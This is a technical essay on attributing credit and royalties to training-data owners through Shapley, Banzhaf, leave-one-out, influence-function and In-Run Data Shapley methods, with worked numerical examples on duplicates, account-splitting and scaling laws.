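Wang and colleagues asked the model for Coca-Cola and DHL logos, which none of the four brands had supplied, and the brands' shares were nearly equal. The researchers consider this an advantage because no brand gets a disproportionate payment. But the fractions always add up to one, so the four brands would still split the whole data fee for a logo to which none of their data contributed much.

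### The cost of trying every combination

The basic scheme needs 16 models for four owners and more than a million for twenty, so Wang and colleagues expect it to work best with a handful of owners. The developer doesn't need to compute shares for every picture sold, because a random sample of sales is enough to estimate the total owed to each owner. Shares are hard to measure for owners with very little data, even when computing power isn't a constraint, because random variation between training runs can be larger than their contribution.

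Later work mostly tries to avoid the training runs. *DUPRE* (2025) considers eight data owners, who can form 256 sets. It measures the value of about 100 sets and predicts the rest with a statistical model. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) samples 64 random orders of arrival and stores the results so that it evaluates each set only once. For twenty sources, this takes at most 1,218 evaluations.

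Another approach is to train one model per owner and work out the combinations afterwards. *Shapley-based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization* (2025) does this for data on which answers people prefer. *Efficient Decentralized Multi-task Dataset Valuation via Model Merging* (2026) fine-tunes a model for each seller and combines the models by arithmetic on their weights. Twenty sellers then need only twenty training runs, although an exact Shapley value still requires testing every merged model.

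In *FlexOlmo*, Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025) built a language model with removable data. It is a mixture of experts, in which a router in each layer sends every piece of text to a few of several subnetworks, called experts. One expert is trained on public data. Each of the other seven is trained alongside a frozen copy of the public expert, on a separate dataset that stands in for a private owner's. Deleting an expert removes that owner's data from the model without retraining. When Shi and colleagues deleted the news expert, scores fell on news writing but hardly changed on unrelated tasks.

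With the public expert as the baseline, the seven owners can form 128 sets. Anyone with the finished experts could measure all 128 values by testing, without further training. Shi and colleagues did not compute Shapley values, but *Cost-Aware Mixture-of-Experts Coordination for Model Markets* (2026) computed them for a mixture of experts on two medical prediction tasks. For each set, it kept only that set's experts and rescaled the router's original weights among them.

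So Shapley values take little compute to calculate for modular models, but deleting an expert is an ablation, which can give a different result from retraining without the owner's data. The total to be divided can also differ. In a test with public data and three private datasets, FlexOlmo averaged 47.8 points, while a mixture of experts with unrestricted access to the same data scored 51.5 but used twice the training compute.

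The router is a smaller difficulty. Shi and colleagues can improve it after assembly by tuning it on public text that resembles each owner's data. They do this with all the experts present, so a strict comparison would repeat the tuning for every set of experts. Skipping the tuning lowers the eight-expert model's average score only slightly, from 52.4 to 51.3.

### Two copies of the same news

Suppose news sources A and B hold the same articles, which are worth 60 whether one source or both supply them. A code source C adds 40 to any set it joins, so the three together are worth 100. Removing A or B alone leaves this total unchanged, and removing C lowers it by 40. These marginal contributions of 0, 0 and 40 leave 60 of the 100 unassigned. The Shapley value divides the 60 equally between A and B, so the credits are 30, 30 and 40.

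Leave-one-out still fails if the marginal contributions are rescaled to sum to 100, because C then receives everything, even though removing both news sources would be a bigger loss than removing C. Wang and colleagues note that duplicates are common in training data. They make a similar objection to *Computational Copyright* (2023), a royalty proposal for AI-generated music that uses an approximation to leave-one-out.

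Duplicates should arguably earn nothing if their owners have yet to produce them. In *Compensation Design*, Anagnostides, Bhawalkar and colleagues (2026) study a platform with a fixed budget, where each creator knows their own costs and decides whether to take part. They assume diminishing returns, under which marginal contributions never sum to more than the total value, so the budget can cover them.

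Suppose the budget is 100 and each source costs 10 to produce. If A and C take part, they earn 60 and 40 for their marginal contributions. B would earn nothing by joining, so it stays out. Under Shapley payments, B would earn 30 by joining, so it would spend 10 producing articles that the platform already has.

Anagnostides and colleagues prove that their marginal-contribution rule always has a stable set of participants, where nobody gains by joining or leaving. Under Shapley payments, there may be no such set. When each creator's cost is small compared with the budget, every stable set under the marginal rule achieves at least about half the value of the best set the budget could cover. This is a good argument about what to produce next, but it doesn't help divide royalties for articles that A and B have already written.

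### How many owners is one owner?

If B splits into two companies, each with the full set of articles, there are three identical news sources and each gets 20 of the 60. B's two companies together collect 40 instead of 30, while A's payment falls from 30 to 20. If B splits into k companies, they collect 60k/(k+1) in total, so nine companies would collect 54. If A and B merge instead, their Shapley value is 60, the same as their combined value before the merger, but their marginal contribution rises from 0 each to 60 for the merged company.

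Owners of complementary data can also gain by splitting it between accounts. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution*, consider two owners whose data is worthless unless both take part. Each gets half. If one splits its data between two accounts, and all three accounts are now necessary, each account gets a third and the splitter gets two thirds. Burnat and Davidson conclude that no rule can both pay exact Shapley values to whatever accounts appear and remove every incentive to open extra ones. A fee per account would help, because in their example an owner's second account gains it a sixth of the total and its third account only a twelfth.

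An owner can also gain by splitting its data among separate companies, even if none of the data is copied or complementary. Suppose four equally good batches of text raise a score to 48, 72, 84 and 90 as they are added, in any order. A and B own two batches each, so each gets 45. B then puts its two batches into separate companies. A's pair adds 72 if it arrives first, 36 if second and 18 if last, so A's Shapley value, the average of these, falls to 42, and B's companies together receive 48.

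Lee, Tang and colleagues (2025) call this a shell company attack in *Faithful Group Shapley Value*. They prove that splitting raises an owner's total share on average whenever the gains from extra data shrink by smaller and smaller amounts, as they do here (48, 24, 12, 6). They also repeated the logo experiment of Wang and colleagues with 30 images per brand, but split Google's images into groups of 20 and 10, and did the same with Sprite's. This raised the two brands' total shares above Vodafone's, even for Vodafone logos.

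Their remedy is to compute a Shapley value for every training example and pay each owner the sum over its examples. If each batch counts as one example, each gets 22.5, so A and B get 45 each however many companies they form. Lee and colleagues prove that this is the only rule that satisfies their versions of Shapley's axioms for groups and makes an owner's payment independent of how the other owners group their data.

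The drawback is that the calculation must cover thousands of examples instead of a few owners. It also needs values for models with almost no training data, which may not produce anything meaningful. Lee and colleagues pad these small training sets with uninformative data, for instance by shuffling the labels. The remedy doesn't prevent copying. If each news source in the earlier example is a single training example, B still collects 40 for its two copies. Lee and colleagues leave open how to stop both copying and splitting for value functions in general.

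*Replication Robust Payoff Allocation in Submodular Cooperative Games* (2020) studies copying under diminishing returns. According to Lee and colleagues' summary of the results, the Banzhaf value and leave-one-out both discourage owners from duplicating their own data. In the news example, the Banzhaf value initially gives the owners 30, 30 and 40. After B splits into two identical companies, each news source adds something only when the other two are absent, which is true of a quarter of the sets, so each gets 15. B's companies still collect 30 in total, and a third company would reduce that to 22.5.

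But A's payment has halved although A did nothing, and the credits now sum to 85. If the payer scales them up to 100, B's companies get about 35 and splitting pays again. The rule also doesn't stop a pirate who owns no articles from copying A's and taking half of A's payment.

Burnat and Davidson group duplicate and near-duplicate data into clusters and calculate the value of each cluster, so that extra copies don't count as extra contributors. On synthetic classification tasks, cheaters who submitted such copies earned 1.74 times what they would have earned honestly under the ordinary Shapley value, but 0.96 times under this method.

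The payer must still divide each cluster's money in a way that doesn't depend on the number of accounts. If the news cluster's 60 were split equally among its three accounts, B would again get 40 for its two. The similarity detector can also merge outlets that wrote similar articles independently if it is too loose, or miss paraphrases if it is too strict. If an owner spreads distinct articles over several accounts, the detector has no matching text to find, so the payer needs evidence about who controls the accounts.

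### A few large sources and a sea of small ones

A realistic training set mixes a few big archives with a vast number of small websites. Milnor and Shapley analysed voting with a similar mix of large and small players in *Values of Large Games II* (1978). They called the small players an ocean, because each is insignificant and they don't act together.

Suppose a skill appears once a model has trained on half of the available data. One archive holds 30% of the data, and many small sources hold the rest. The archive's marginal contribution is zero, because the other 70% is enough for the skill to appear. Each small source's marginal contribution is also zero, so none of the skill's value is assigned.

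The Shapley value is calculated as if the sources arrived in random order. The amount of ocean data present when the archive arrives is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 70% of the total. The archive completes the required half if that amount is between 20% and 50%. Its share is the probability of this, which is 0.3/0.7, or about 43%. *Pool Formation in Oceanic Games* (Kiayias, Koutsoupias and colleagues, 2025) derives the same formula for pools of cryptocurrency holders who need a minimum stake to earn rewards.

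The archive thus gets a larger share of the royalties than its 30% share of the data, and it would lose money by splitting. Two archives with 15% of the data each would collect about 34% of the royalties between them, and a large number of tiny ones would collect 30%. The result depends on when the skill appears.

| Data needed for the skill | Archive's marginal contribution | Archive's Shapley share | Total share if the archive splits into tiny sources |
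|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | 14% | 30% |
| 50% | 0 | 43% | 30% |
| 80% | 100% | 29% | 30% |

If 10% of the data is enough for the skill, the ocean usually supplies that much before the archive is added. In that case, splitting more than doubles the archive's share. If the skill needs 80% of the data, the model can't acquire it without the archive, so the archive's marginal contribution is the whole value. The small sources still have marginal contributions of zero, so the Euler condition holds. But the archive's Shapley share is lower than when half the data was enough, because most of the ocean is now necessary too.

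A score that improves gradually is a sum of many small steps, each with its own threshold. Because the Shapley value is additive, the archive's share is the average of its shares in those steps, weighted by their size. When most of the improvement comes early, as it often does with training data, a large owner has reason to split into smaller ones.

These figures also depend on the assumption that a large source is equally likely to arrive at any point among the small ones. Hart's *Values of Mixed Games* shows that a game with both large players and an ocean of small ones generally has infinitely many values, which correspond to different ways of placing the large players among the small. Grouping matters much less when all the players are small. Wooders and Zame prove that, in a broad class of large games, a small group acting together has nearly the same Shapley value as its members acting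 separately.

### Payment schemes in 2026

Most payers use much simpler rules. Parallel (2026), which sells web access for AI agents, says existing licences between publishers and AI companies are individually negotiated flat fees. The network services company Cloudflare lets site owners charge AI crawlers for each request, Hoodline (2026) reports. Shutterstock pays contributors 20% of its revenue from licensing images for AI training, according to *Who Owns the Output?* (2025). Parallel's own scheme, Index, began in May 2026 and pays websites according to an estimated Shapley value. It covers pages that agents read while doing a task, not training data, so measuring a page's contribution needs no retraining. Parallel describes the Shapley value as a source's marginal contribution and promises more money for content that is hard to replace, but the two measures differ sharply when two outlets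 carry the same story.

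## Thousands of training examples removed one at a time

Removing a whole news archive from the training data may change a model's behaviour, but removing a single article usually doesn't. Most training sets consist of very many such small contributors. Their number alone doesn't close the Euler gap. In the replication argument, the gap can close only because the total doubles when the number of contributors doubles. A model's improvement doesn't double when its training data does, and the marginal contributions of a million examples can add up to less than a hundredth of that improvement.

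### Diminishing returns to data

*Test loss* measures how badly a model predicts data it hasn't trained on. Some of it is irreducible, because nobody can always predict the next word of a text. The rest, the reducible loss, tends to fall as a power of the number n of training examples:

$$L(n) = A\,n^{-b}.$$

Here A is the reducible loss after one example, and a larger b means faster learning. Removing one of the n examples raises the loss by about $bA\,n^{-b-1}$, the slope of the curve, so the n increases sum to

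$$n \cdot bA\,n^{-b-1} = b\,L(n).$$

This is Euler's theorem for a function that is homogeneous of degree −b. The marginal contributions add up to b times the remaining loss, but the amount to divide is the loss training has removed, A − L(n), measured from a model trained on one example because the formula is infinite at zero. The examples don't have to be equally useful, since the sum depends only on the average effect of removing one.

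With b = 0.3 and a million examples, 1.6% of the initial loss remains. The marginal contributions sum to 0.3 times that, or about 0.5% of the total improvement, so the Euler gap is about −99.5% of that improvement. A larger training set increases the shortfall.

| Training examples | Loss remaining, as a share of A | Sum of marginal contributions, as a share of the improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 12.6% | 4.3% |
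| 1,000,000 | 1.6% | 0.5% |
| 1,000,000,000 | 0.2% | 0.06% |

An exponent of 0.3 is realistic for language models. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) cites 0.28 from Chinchilla, a 2022 DeepMind study, and about 1/3 for the later part of training. Early training fits the lower exponents, 0.14 to 0.19, that researchers predict from the statistics of language. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) predicts about 0.18 for TinyStories, a dataset of simple stories, based on how quickly extra context reduces uncertainty about the next word and how quickly correlations between words fade with distance. With a million examples, the marginal contributions would sum to 1.6% of the improvement at b = 0.18 and 0.3% at b = 1/3.

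The fitted exponent also depends on how researchers treat the irreducible loss. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) reports that, for six models of different sizes, leaving it out of the fit changed the exponent for model size by nearly a factor of two. None of these papers uses exponents to divide credit, but any exponent in this range would leave almost all of the improvement unassigned.

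The Shapley value assigns the whole improvement by counting what examples contribute when added early as well as late. In a random order with b = 0.3, the first 10,000 of a million examples produce about 95% of the improvement. Every example has the same chance of being among them, so the average Shapley value is a millionth of the total, about 207 times the average marginal contribution measured by removing one example from the full set.

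### Influence functions and their zero sum

Retraining a large model a million times to measure the effect of each removal is infeasible. Influence functions, a method from classical statistics, estimate these effects from a single trained model. Each example i has a weight $w_i$ in the training loss, so that training minimises $\sum_i w_i \ell_i(\theta)$, where θ denotes the model's parameters and $\ell_i$ is the loss on example i. All the weights start at 1. The *influence* of example i on a behaviour f is the derivative of f with respect to $w_i$, including the effect of $w_i$ on the trained parameters.

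At the minimum $\hat\theta$, the gradients of the examples' losses cancel. Raising $w_i$ slightly adds a push in the direction of example i's gradient, and the parameters move until everything cancels again. The Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, tells us how much the total gradient changes as the parameters move. They therefore move by $-H^{-1}\nabla\ell_i$ per unit of extra weight, and multiplying by the slope of f gives

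$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial w_i} = -\nabla f(\hat\theta)^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla \ell_i(\hat\theta).$$

Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, use the same formula with the opposite sign, because they measure the effect of removing examples. They don't discuss what the influences add up to, but the formula implies that the sum is zero at an exact minimum, whatever behaviour f measures. Only the last factor, a gradient, depends on i, and at an exact minimum those gradients sum to zero.

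Multiplying every training example's weight by the same positive number multiplies the whole training loss by that number, which leaves its minimum where it was. The trained model is therefore homogeneous of degree 0 in these weights. By Euler's theorem, the sum of each weight times the derivative of f with respect to that weight is 0 times f, which is zero.

A model with one parameter, its estimate of a quantity, illustrates this. Trained on the values 2, 4 and 9 with half the squared error as its loss, it estimates their average, 5. The influences of the three values on that estimate are −1, −1/3 and 4/3, which sum to zero and so account for none of the 5.

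The effects of real removals needn't sum to zero. Suppose the true value is 6, so the estimate's squared error is 1. Removing either the 2 or the 4 lowers the error to 0.25, and removing the 9 raises it to 9. These changes of −0.75, −0.75 and +8 sum to 6.5, while the changes predicted from the influences, −2, −2/3 and +8/3, sum to zero. All of the 6.5 comes from the squares of the shifts in the estimate, which a first derivative leaves out. The power law behaves similarly, since the small sum b·L(n) reflects the loss of distinct examples, and putting more weight on all the old examples doesn't add any new ones.

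### A fixed penalty and an exact sum

Many training losses include a penalty that keeps the parameters small, usually $\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2$. If λ stays fixed while all the example weights double, the data count for more relative to the penalty and the minimum moves. The gradients of the examples' losses now sum to $-\lambda\hat\theta$ instead of zero, so the influences sum to

$$\lambda\, \nabla f(\hat\theta)^\top (H + \lambda I)^{-1}\, \hat\theta,$$

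where H covers the examples alone and I is the identity matrix. This sum is the effect of weakening the penalty, and in general it doesn't equal f either.

The penalty does make a different exact sum possible. Rearranging the condition for the minimum gives $\hat\theta = -\frac{1}{\lambda}\sum_i \nabla\ell_i(\hat\theta)$, so the parameters are themselves a sum with one term per example. If a prediction is linear in the parameters, say $\hat\theta^\top x$ for a test input x, it splits in the same way:

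$$\hat\theta^\top x = \sum_i \Bigl(-\frac{1}{\lambda}\, \nabla \ell_i(\hat\theta)^\top x\Bigr).$$

Methods that use such a split are called representer points. *Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?* (Tian, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes them as decomposing a prediction into training points' values. With λ = 2, the estimate from 2, 4 and 9 shrinks from 5 to 3, and the representer credits add up to 3.

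| Training value | Influence, no penalty | Influence, λ = 2 | Representer credit, λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −1.00 | −0.2 | −0.5 |
| 4 | −0.33 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| 9 | 1.33 | 1.2 | 3.0 |
| Sum | 0 | 1.2 | 3.0 |
| Model's estimate | 5 | 3 | 3 |

These credits sum to the estimate, but they don't measure the effect of removing an example. Removing the 9 lowers the estimate by 1.5, half its credit of 3. A weak penalty makes the credits very large. With λ = 0.01, they are about −298, −98 and 402, although the estimate is only 4.98. In a deep network, the identity applies to the final linear layer if the earlier layers stay fixed, so it gives examples no credit for their effect on those layers.

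Deep networks also often violate the influence formula's assumptions. According to *Interpreting output of Deep Nets*, a chapter of Princeton lecture notes, training rarely ends exactly at a minimum and the Hessian usually has some slightly negative eigenvalues. Practitioners therefore add a small multiple of the identity to the Hessian before inverting it. With this change, the influences still sum to zero at an exact minimum, because the gradients cancel there. If training stops earlier, the gradients don't cancel, and the influences can have a nonzero sum.

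### From single examples to groups

When f is a test prediction or a test loss, the influence of a group is the sum of its members' influences. For the whole training set of an unpenalised model, that sum is zero, so the method predicts that deleting all the data would not change f. The prediction should be more accurate for smaller groups, and Koh and colleagues measured by how much.

They trained penalised logistic regression models on five datasets with between 1,800 and 55,000 examples. From each dataset they removed 1,700 groups, each containing between 0.25% and 25% of the examples, and retrained after each removal. Most of the groups consisted of similar examples, which should make the approximation fail badly, because removing one example from a tight cluster may hardly matter even when removing the whole cluster does.

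The influences ranked the groups well, with Spearman correlations between 0.89 and 0.99 (1 means identical rankings, and about 0 means unrelated ones). The predicted sizes were much less accurate, and usually too small. One reason is that the formula uses the Hessian of the full dataset. After a group is removed, the remaining data constrain the parameters less, so the parameters move further. When Koh and colleagues recomputed the Hessian without the group, their predictions were much closer to the true effect. They also constructed artificial cases in which the ranking fails, so the high correlations depend on properties of real datasets that the theory doesn't guarantee.

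A good ranking is enough to find the most influential group, but setting royalties requires knowing how much influence each group had. In a second test, with 392,702 language examples written by crowdworkers, a worker's total influence was unrelated to how many examples they had written, so paying workers per example would have poorly reflected their influence on the model.

### Data Shapley against leave-one-out

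In *Data Shapley*, Ghorbani and Zou (2019) compared the Shapley value with leave-one-out for individual examples. In one experiment they deliberately mislabelled some of the training data, then checked the examples in order of credit, starting with the lowest. A good rule should give the mislabelled examples the least credit, so that they are checked first.

They did this for 3,000 emails with 600 wrong labels, 1,000 flower images with 100, and 1,000 clothing images with 100, using a different kind of model for each. Finding the wrong labels took the fewest checks with the Shapley value in all three cases. Leave-one-out did reasonably well on the flowers, where the model was a logistic regression, but it was about as slow as checking at random on the emails and the clothing.

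A second set of experiments used records from UK Biobank, a British health database, to predict breast and skin cancer. Each model trained on 1,000 patients, half of whom later received the diagnosis. Removing the patients with the highest Shapley values quickly lowered the model's accuracy, and removing those with the lowest values raised it. Ghorbani and Zou then ranked 2,000 new patients by their similarity to patients with high Shapley values. Adding the top-ranked patients improved the model more than adding random patients or patients chosen using leave-one-out.

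The credits also helped with poor data from the web. A skin-lesion classifier trained on 1,155 images from an image search had an accuracy of 29.6% on images labelled by experts. Its accuracy rose to 37.8% after the researchers deleted the training images with negative credit and weighted the rest in proportion to their credit.

Each random order can be cut short because returns diminish as examples are added. At b = 0.3, the first 250 of 1,000 examples produce 93% of the improvement. In tests by Ghorbani and Zou, stopping after the first quarter of each order gave rankings that correlated at about 0.8 with those from the full calculation.

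All these experiments test whether the credits rank the examples usefully. Multiplying every credit by ten would not have changed the results, so they don't depend on whether the credits add up to the total.

### Noise between training runs

Neural networks start from random parameters and train on their data in random order, so two runs on identical data give different scores. At b = 0.3 with a million examples, removing one example loses on average about five billionths of the total improvement. Differences between runs can easily hide an effect that small.

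Wang and Jia (2022), in *Data Banzhaf*, showed that the credits are unstable even on a small scale. They estimated values for 20 images from CIFAR10, a standard collection of small photographs, in five runs that differed only in their random seeds. The average Spearman correlation between runs was about 0.001 for leave-one-out and 0.038 for the Shapley value. Five of the images had wrong labels, but their estimates overlapped heavily with those of the correctly labelled images.

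The Banzhaf value, which weights all subsets equally, did far better, with a correlation of 0.856. To estimate it, Wang and Jia train models on random subsets and, for each example, compare the average score of the models trained with it to the average score of those trained without it. They use every model to estimate every example's value, so the noise averages out faster. They prove that the Banzhaf value tolerates more worst-case noise than any other rule in its family, which includes the Shapley value and leave-one-out.

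A rule's margin of protection is the smallest disturbance to the scores that could reverse the order of two clearly different examples. If leave-one-out has a margin of 1, the Shapley value has 5.8 for ten examples and the Banzhaf value has 16. For twenty examples, the figures are 13 and 512. The total noise also grows with the number of examples, because n examples have 2ⁿ subsets to score. If every score has independent noise of the same size, the total disturbance grows at the same rate as the Banzhaf margin and faster than the margins of the other rules.

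The drawback is that Banzhaf values don't add up to the total. Wang and Jia think this matters little in machine learning, because a test score is rarely an amount of money and most uses of data values, such as finding bad labels, need only a ranking.

The shortfall is large under a power law. Each rule effectively measures what an example adds when a certain fraction of the other examples is already present. For leave-one-out, that fraction is 100%. For the Banzhaf value, it is very close to half, because almost all subsets of a large set contain about half its members. The Shapley value averages over all fractions equally. The figures below follow from the power law with b = 0.3 and a million examples.

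| Fraction of the other examples present | Sum of all credits, as a share of the improvement |
|---|---|
| 100% (leave-one-out) | 0.5% |
| 50% (Banzhaf) | 1.2% |
| 10% | 10% |
| 1% | 192% |
| Average over all fractions (Shapley) | 100% |

Datamodels, a method covered in the Princeton notes, fit a linear formula to the results of many networks, each trained on a random subset of the data. The researcher chooses what fraction of the data every subset contains. The formula fits surprisingly well, but its coefficients change with that fraction, as the table would suggest.

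The evidence that the Banzhaf value is better in practice is mixed. Wang and Jia used each rule's credits to weight the training examples on 13 datasets, and the Banzhaf weights gave the best or joint best accuracy on 11 of them. The differences were often small. On CIFAR10, for example, accuracy was 64.2% with Banzhaf weights, 63.5% with Shapley weights and 60.9% with equal weights. When the credits were used to find wrong labels, the Banzhaf value had the top score on only six of the 13 datasets, and the Shapley value beat it on four.

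Run-to-run noise remains a problem for any method that compares separately trained models. Averaging several runs for each subset reduces the noise but multiplies the computation. Influence functions and In-Run Data Shapley both avoid retraining, the latter by crediting examples during a single run. In 2025, Zhang and colleagues still listed the computation needed for retraining as the main limitation of leave-one-out. The largest model Tian and colleagues used to test Shapley-based selection in 2026 was Llama-2-7B, Meta's open language model with seven billion parameters. They estimated its Shapley values with a faster substitute for repeated fine-tuning, and they believe the model's size matches the largest scale in related work.

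### Choosing data by its credit

A developer who can afford only some of the data might buy the examples with the highest Shapley values. Experiments have given mixed results on whether this works better than choosing at random. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks*, explain why it can fail.

In one example, a test has three equal parts, A, B and C, and three clients offer data. In the first case, each client's data covers a different part, and any two clients together score 2/3. In the second case, clients 1 and 2 both cover A and B, while client 3 covers C. Clients 1 and 2 together score 2/3, but 1 and 3 together score 1. Every client's Shapley value is 1/3 in both cases. A buyer who can afford data from two clients and sees only the Shapley values can't tell that client 3 is essential in the second case.

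Wang, Yang and colleagues turn this into a theorem. Suppose a method uses only the Shapley values to judge which of two datasets is better. Its worst-case probability of being right when the first is better and its worst-case probability of being right when the second is better add up to at most 1, which a coin flip also achieves. This is because n Shapley values are too few to determine the scores of 2ⁿ subsets, so very different value functions can have the same Shapley values.

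The theorem allows any value function, but those used in practice are better behaved. If swapping a bad example for a clean one never lowers the score, the Shapley value ranks the clean examples above the bad ones. This helps explain its good results on mislabelled examples. The Shapley value also works when the score is an increasing function of a simple sum of the examples' qualities.

The selection problem remains even without the adding-up requirement. The theorem extends to leave-one-out and the Banzhaf value, and in the three-client example the Banzhaf values are also 1/3 each in both cases.

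Tian and colleagues reply that Shapley values contain enough information if the developer doesn't reduce them to one number per example. Their method, NASH, calculates a separate set of Shapley values for each test question. This takes almost no extra time, because the models have to answer every question anyway. NASH then selects examples one by one, giving less weight to further credit for a question once the chosen examples already have a lot of it.

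In the second case above, clients 1 and 2 each have a Shapley value of 1/2 for each of parts A and B, and client 3 has a value of 1 for part C. If the buyer has already chosen client 1, client 2 would add credit only for A and B, which client 1 already covers, so the method ranks client 3 higher. Adding up each client's credits would have left clients 2 and 3 tied.

On six tasks with no added errors in the data, including fine-tuning Llama-2-7B, NASH selected better training sets than random choice and ordinary Data Shapley at every size tested. The advantage remained when the researchers added wrong labels to the training data. NASH also improved selection with Banzhaf values, which performed poorly without it.

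This identifies the fault more precisely than the argument against the efficiency axiom does. The axiom requires credits to add up only over the full training set, so the credits of a smaller set's members can sum to far more or less than that set would achieve alone. Dividing a fixed sum of money still requires an adding-up rule, but selecting examples requires information about which ones overlap.

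### Crediting 1.67 million users

*Attributing Emergence in Million-Agent Systems* (2026) divides credit among far more contributors than Data Shapley has handled. The contributors are users of the social network Bluesky rather than training examples, and the credit is for measures of their collective activity. The researchers wanted to know whether small panels, like those in language-model simulations of societies, give the same credits as a whole population.

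The study covers 1,671,587 active users and five topics over two weeks in April 2026. It describes each user by log(1 + count) for three counts: followers, posts on the topic and replies received. One of its measures, heat, is log(1 + H), where H is the product of the three logarithms' averages over all users. Because this formula is explicit, the researchers could calculate Aumann–Shapley values directly, in about nine milliseconds for a million users. There is no such formula for a trained network's score as a function of its training examples.

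The study doesn't report the sum of marginal contributions, but it can be derived from the formula. H is homogeneous of degree 3, because doubling everyone's three numbers doubles each average and so multiplies H by eight. The infinitesimal marginal contributions to heat therefore sum to 3H/(1 + H). When H is 1, the sum is 1.5 and the heat is 0.69. When H is 100, the sum is 2.97 and the heat is 4.6. The gap changes sign even though the number of users stays the same. The Aumann–Shapley values sum to the heat in both cases.

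For discussion of the topic Mythos, the 1% of users with the most followers got 3.7% of the credit, the next 9% got 19.9%, and the remaining 90% got 76.4%. In panels of 100 drawn from the most visible 5% of users, the top two groups got 48% of the credit, about twice their 24% in the full population.

Most of that shift comes from the biased choice of users. In random panels of 100, the top 1% got only 0.8% of the credit, below the 3.7% for the whole population, so small panel size alone didn't inflate their share. Small random panels are still unreliable because they contain only one member of the top 1% on average, and the study drew only ten panels per topic. For the Masters golf tournament, the random panels gave the top 1% of users 7.4% of the credit, compared with 4.4% in the full population, because a single prominent user can dominate a small panel.

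The study proves that a researcher with only a small panel can always correct the panel's credits by multiplying them all by one factor if the collective measure is an average of separate scores for each user. Each user's credit then depends only on that user's own score, and only the total changes with the panel.

It can fail when users interact. Suppose three users have activity levels of 1, 1 and 2, and the measure is the sum of the products of all pairs of levels, divided by the square of the number of users. The credit shares are 30%, 30% and 40%. In a panel of just the first and third users, each gets 50%. The first user's share has grown by a factor of 5/3 and the third's by 5/4, so no single factor can correct both.

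The abstract overstates the result by claiming that a correcting factor exists exactly when the measure is such an average. The proof shows only that some other measures fail, and the researchers conjecture that all of them do. The square of average activity is a counterexample, because it isn't an average of separate scores, yet one factor always corrects every share. Each user's share is that user's activity divided by the total, so the three users get 25%, 25% and 50%. In the panel of two, the two users get 1/3 and 2/3, and a factor of 4/3 corrects both shares.

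After the best possible rescaling of the biased panels, the remaining error was 10% to 30% for heat and about 90% for the variance of activity. For the variance, *Attributing Emergence in Million-Agent Systems* derives an exact formula, in which the error is zero if the panel's average activity matches the population's. Larger random panels come closer to that average, and on Mythos their error fell from 4.6% with 100 users to 0.16% with 100,000. Panels from the visible 5% still had an error of about 90% with 10,000 users, because a larger sample from the same pool has the same bias.

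## A language model's training run, credited step by step

Developers usually train a large language model only once, so they have no models trained on smaller datasets to compare it with. But a single run consists of thousands of small updates, each based on a different handful of texts. *Data Shapley in One Training Run* (Wang, Mittal and colleagues, 2025) calculates Shapley values for every update and adds them up over the run to get a total called In-Run Data Shapley.

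### The value of one update

At step t, the model has parameters $w_t$ and receives a batch of training examples. Each example i has a gradient $g_i$, the direction in which its loss rises fastest. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) moves the parameters in the opposite direction to the sum of these gradients, over a distance set by the learning rate η. The value of a subset S of the batch is the fall in the loss L on a validation text if only the examples in S contribute to the step:

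$$v_t(S) = L(w_t) - L\Bigl(w_t - \eta \sum_{i \in S} g_i\Bigr).$$

Wang and colleagues use the opposite sign, so a helpful example has a negative score in their formulas. An example outside a step's batch gets no credit for that step. Because of the efficiency axiom, each step's credits add up to the fall in loss at that step, so over the whole run they add up to the total fall.

If the step is short, the loss changes almost in a straight line. With $g_{\text{val}}$ for the gradient of the validation loss,

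$$v_t(S) \approx \eta \sum_{i \in S} g_{\text{val}} \cdot g_i.$$

In this first-order approximation, each example adds $\eta\, g_{\text{val}} \cdot g_i$ regardless of which others are present, so this amount is both its marginal contribution and its Shapley value. If each gradient has an adjustable weight, the value is linear in the weights. It therefore has constant returns, so the Euler condition holds and each example's Euler credit is the same amount. An example gets positive credit when the update that improves the model's prediction of that example also improves its prediction of the validation text.

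### Two examples in one batch

The loss is actually curved, and a second-order approximation takes this into account:

$$v_t(S) \approx \eta \sum_{i \in S} g_{\text{val}} \cdot g_i - \frac{\eta^2}{2} \sum_{i \in S} \sum_{j \in S} g_i^\top H g_j,$$

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the validation loss. Each pair of different examples appears twice in the double sum, so its synergy is $-\eta^2 g_i^\top H g_j$. The Shapley value gives half of this to each member of the pair. The credit of example i is then

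$$\phi_i = \eta\, g_{\text{val}} \cdot g_i - \frac{\eta^2}{2}\, g_i^\top H \sum_{j} g_j,$$

with the sum running over the whole batch, including i. This is the formula that Wang and colleagues prove. They don't calculate what the marginal contributions add up to, but the answer follows from the same expansion. Marginal contributions count each pair's synergy twice, so the Euler gap is the sum of the pair synergies, $-\eta^2 \sum_{i<j} g_i^\top H g_j$.

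Suppose a model has one parameter, $w$, which starts at 0, and a validation loss of $(w-10)^2/2$, which starts at 50. Training examples A and B have gradients of −10 and −20, and the learning rate is 0.1. A alone would move $w$ to 1 and lower the loss by 9.5. B alone would move it to 2 and lower the loss by 18. Together they move it to 3 and lower the loss by 25.5.

| | A | B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
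| First-order credit | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Marginal contribution | 7.5 | 16 | 23.5 |
| Shapley value | 8.5 | 17 | 25.5 |

Both examples push the parameter towards 10, and each helps less when the other has already brought it closer. Their synergy is −2, which is also the Euler gap. The first-order credits exceed the true fall by 4.5 because they ignore curvature.

### Larger batches and shorter steps

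In practice, developers average the gradients in a batch instead of adding them. Each example in a large batch then has very little effect on the step, which might seem to be the infinitesimal margin that Edgeworth and Clark had in mind. But the gap doesn't close. With n examples, each pair's synergy shrinks in proportion to 1/n², while the number of pairs grows roughly as n²/2. Writing a bar for an average over the batch, the gap is

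$$-\frac{\eta^2}{2}\Bigl(\bar g^\top H\, \bar g - \frac{1}{n}\,\overline{g_i^\top H g_i}\Bigr).$$

Only the second term disappears as n grows. The first stays the same size as long as the average gradient does.

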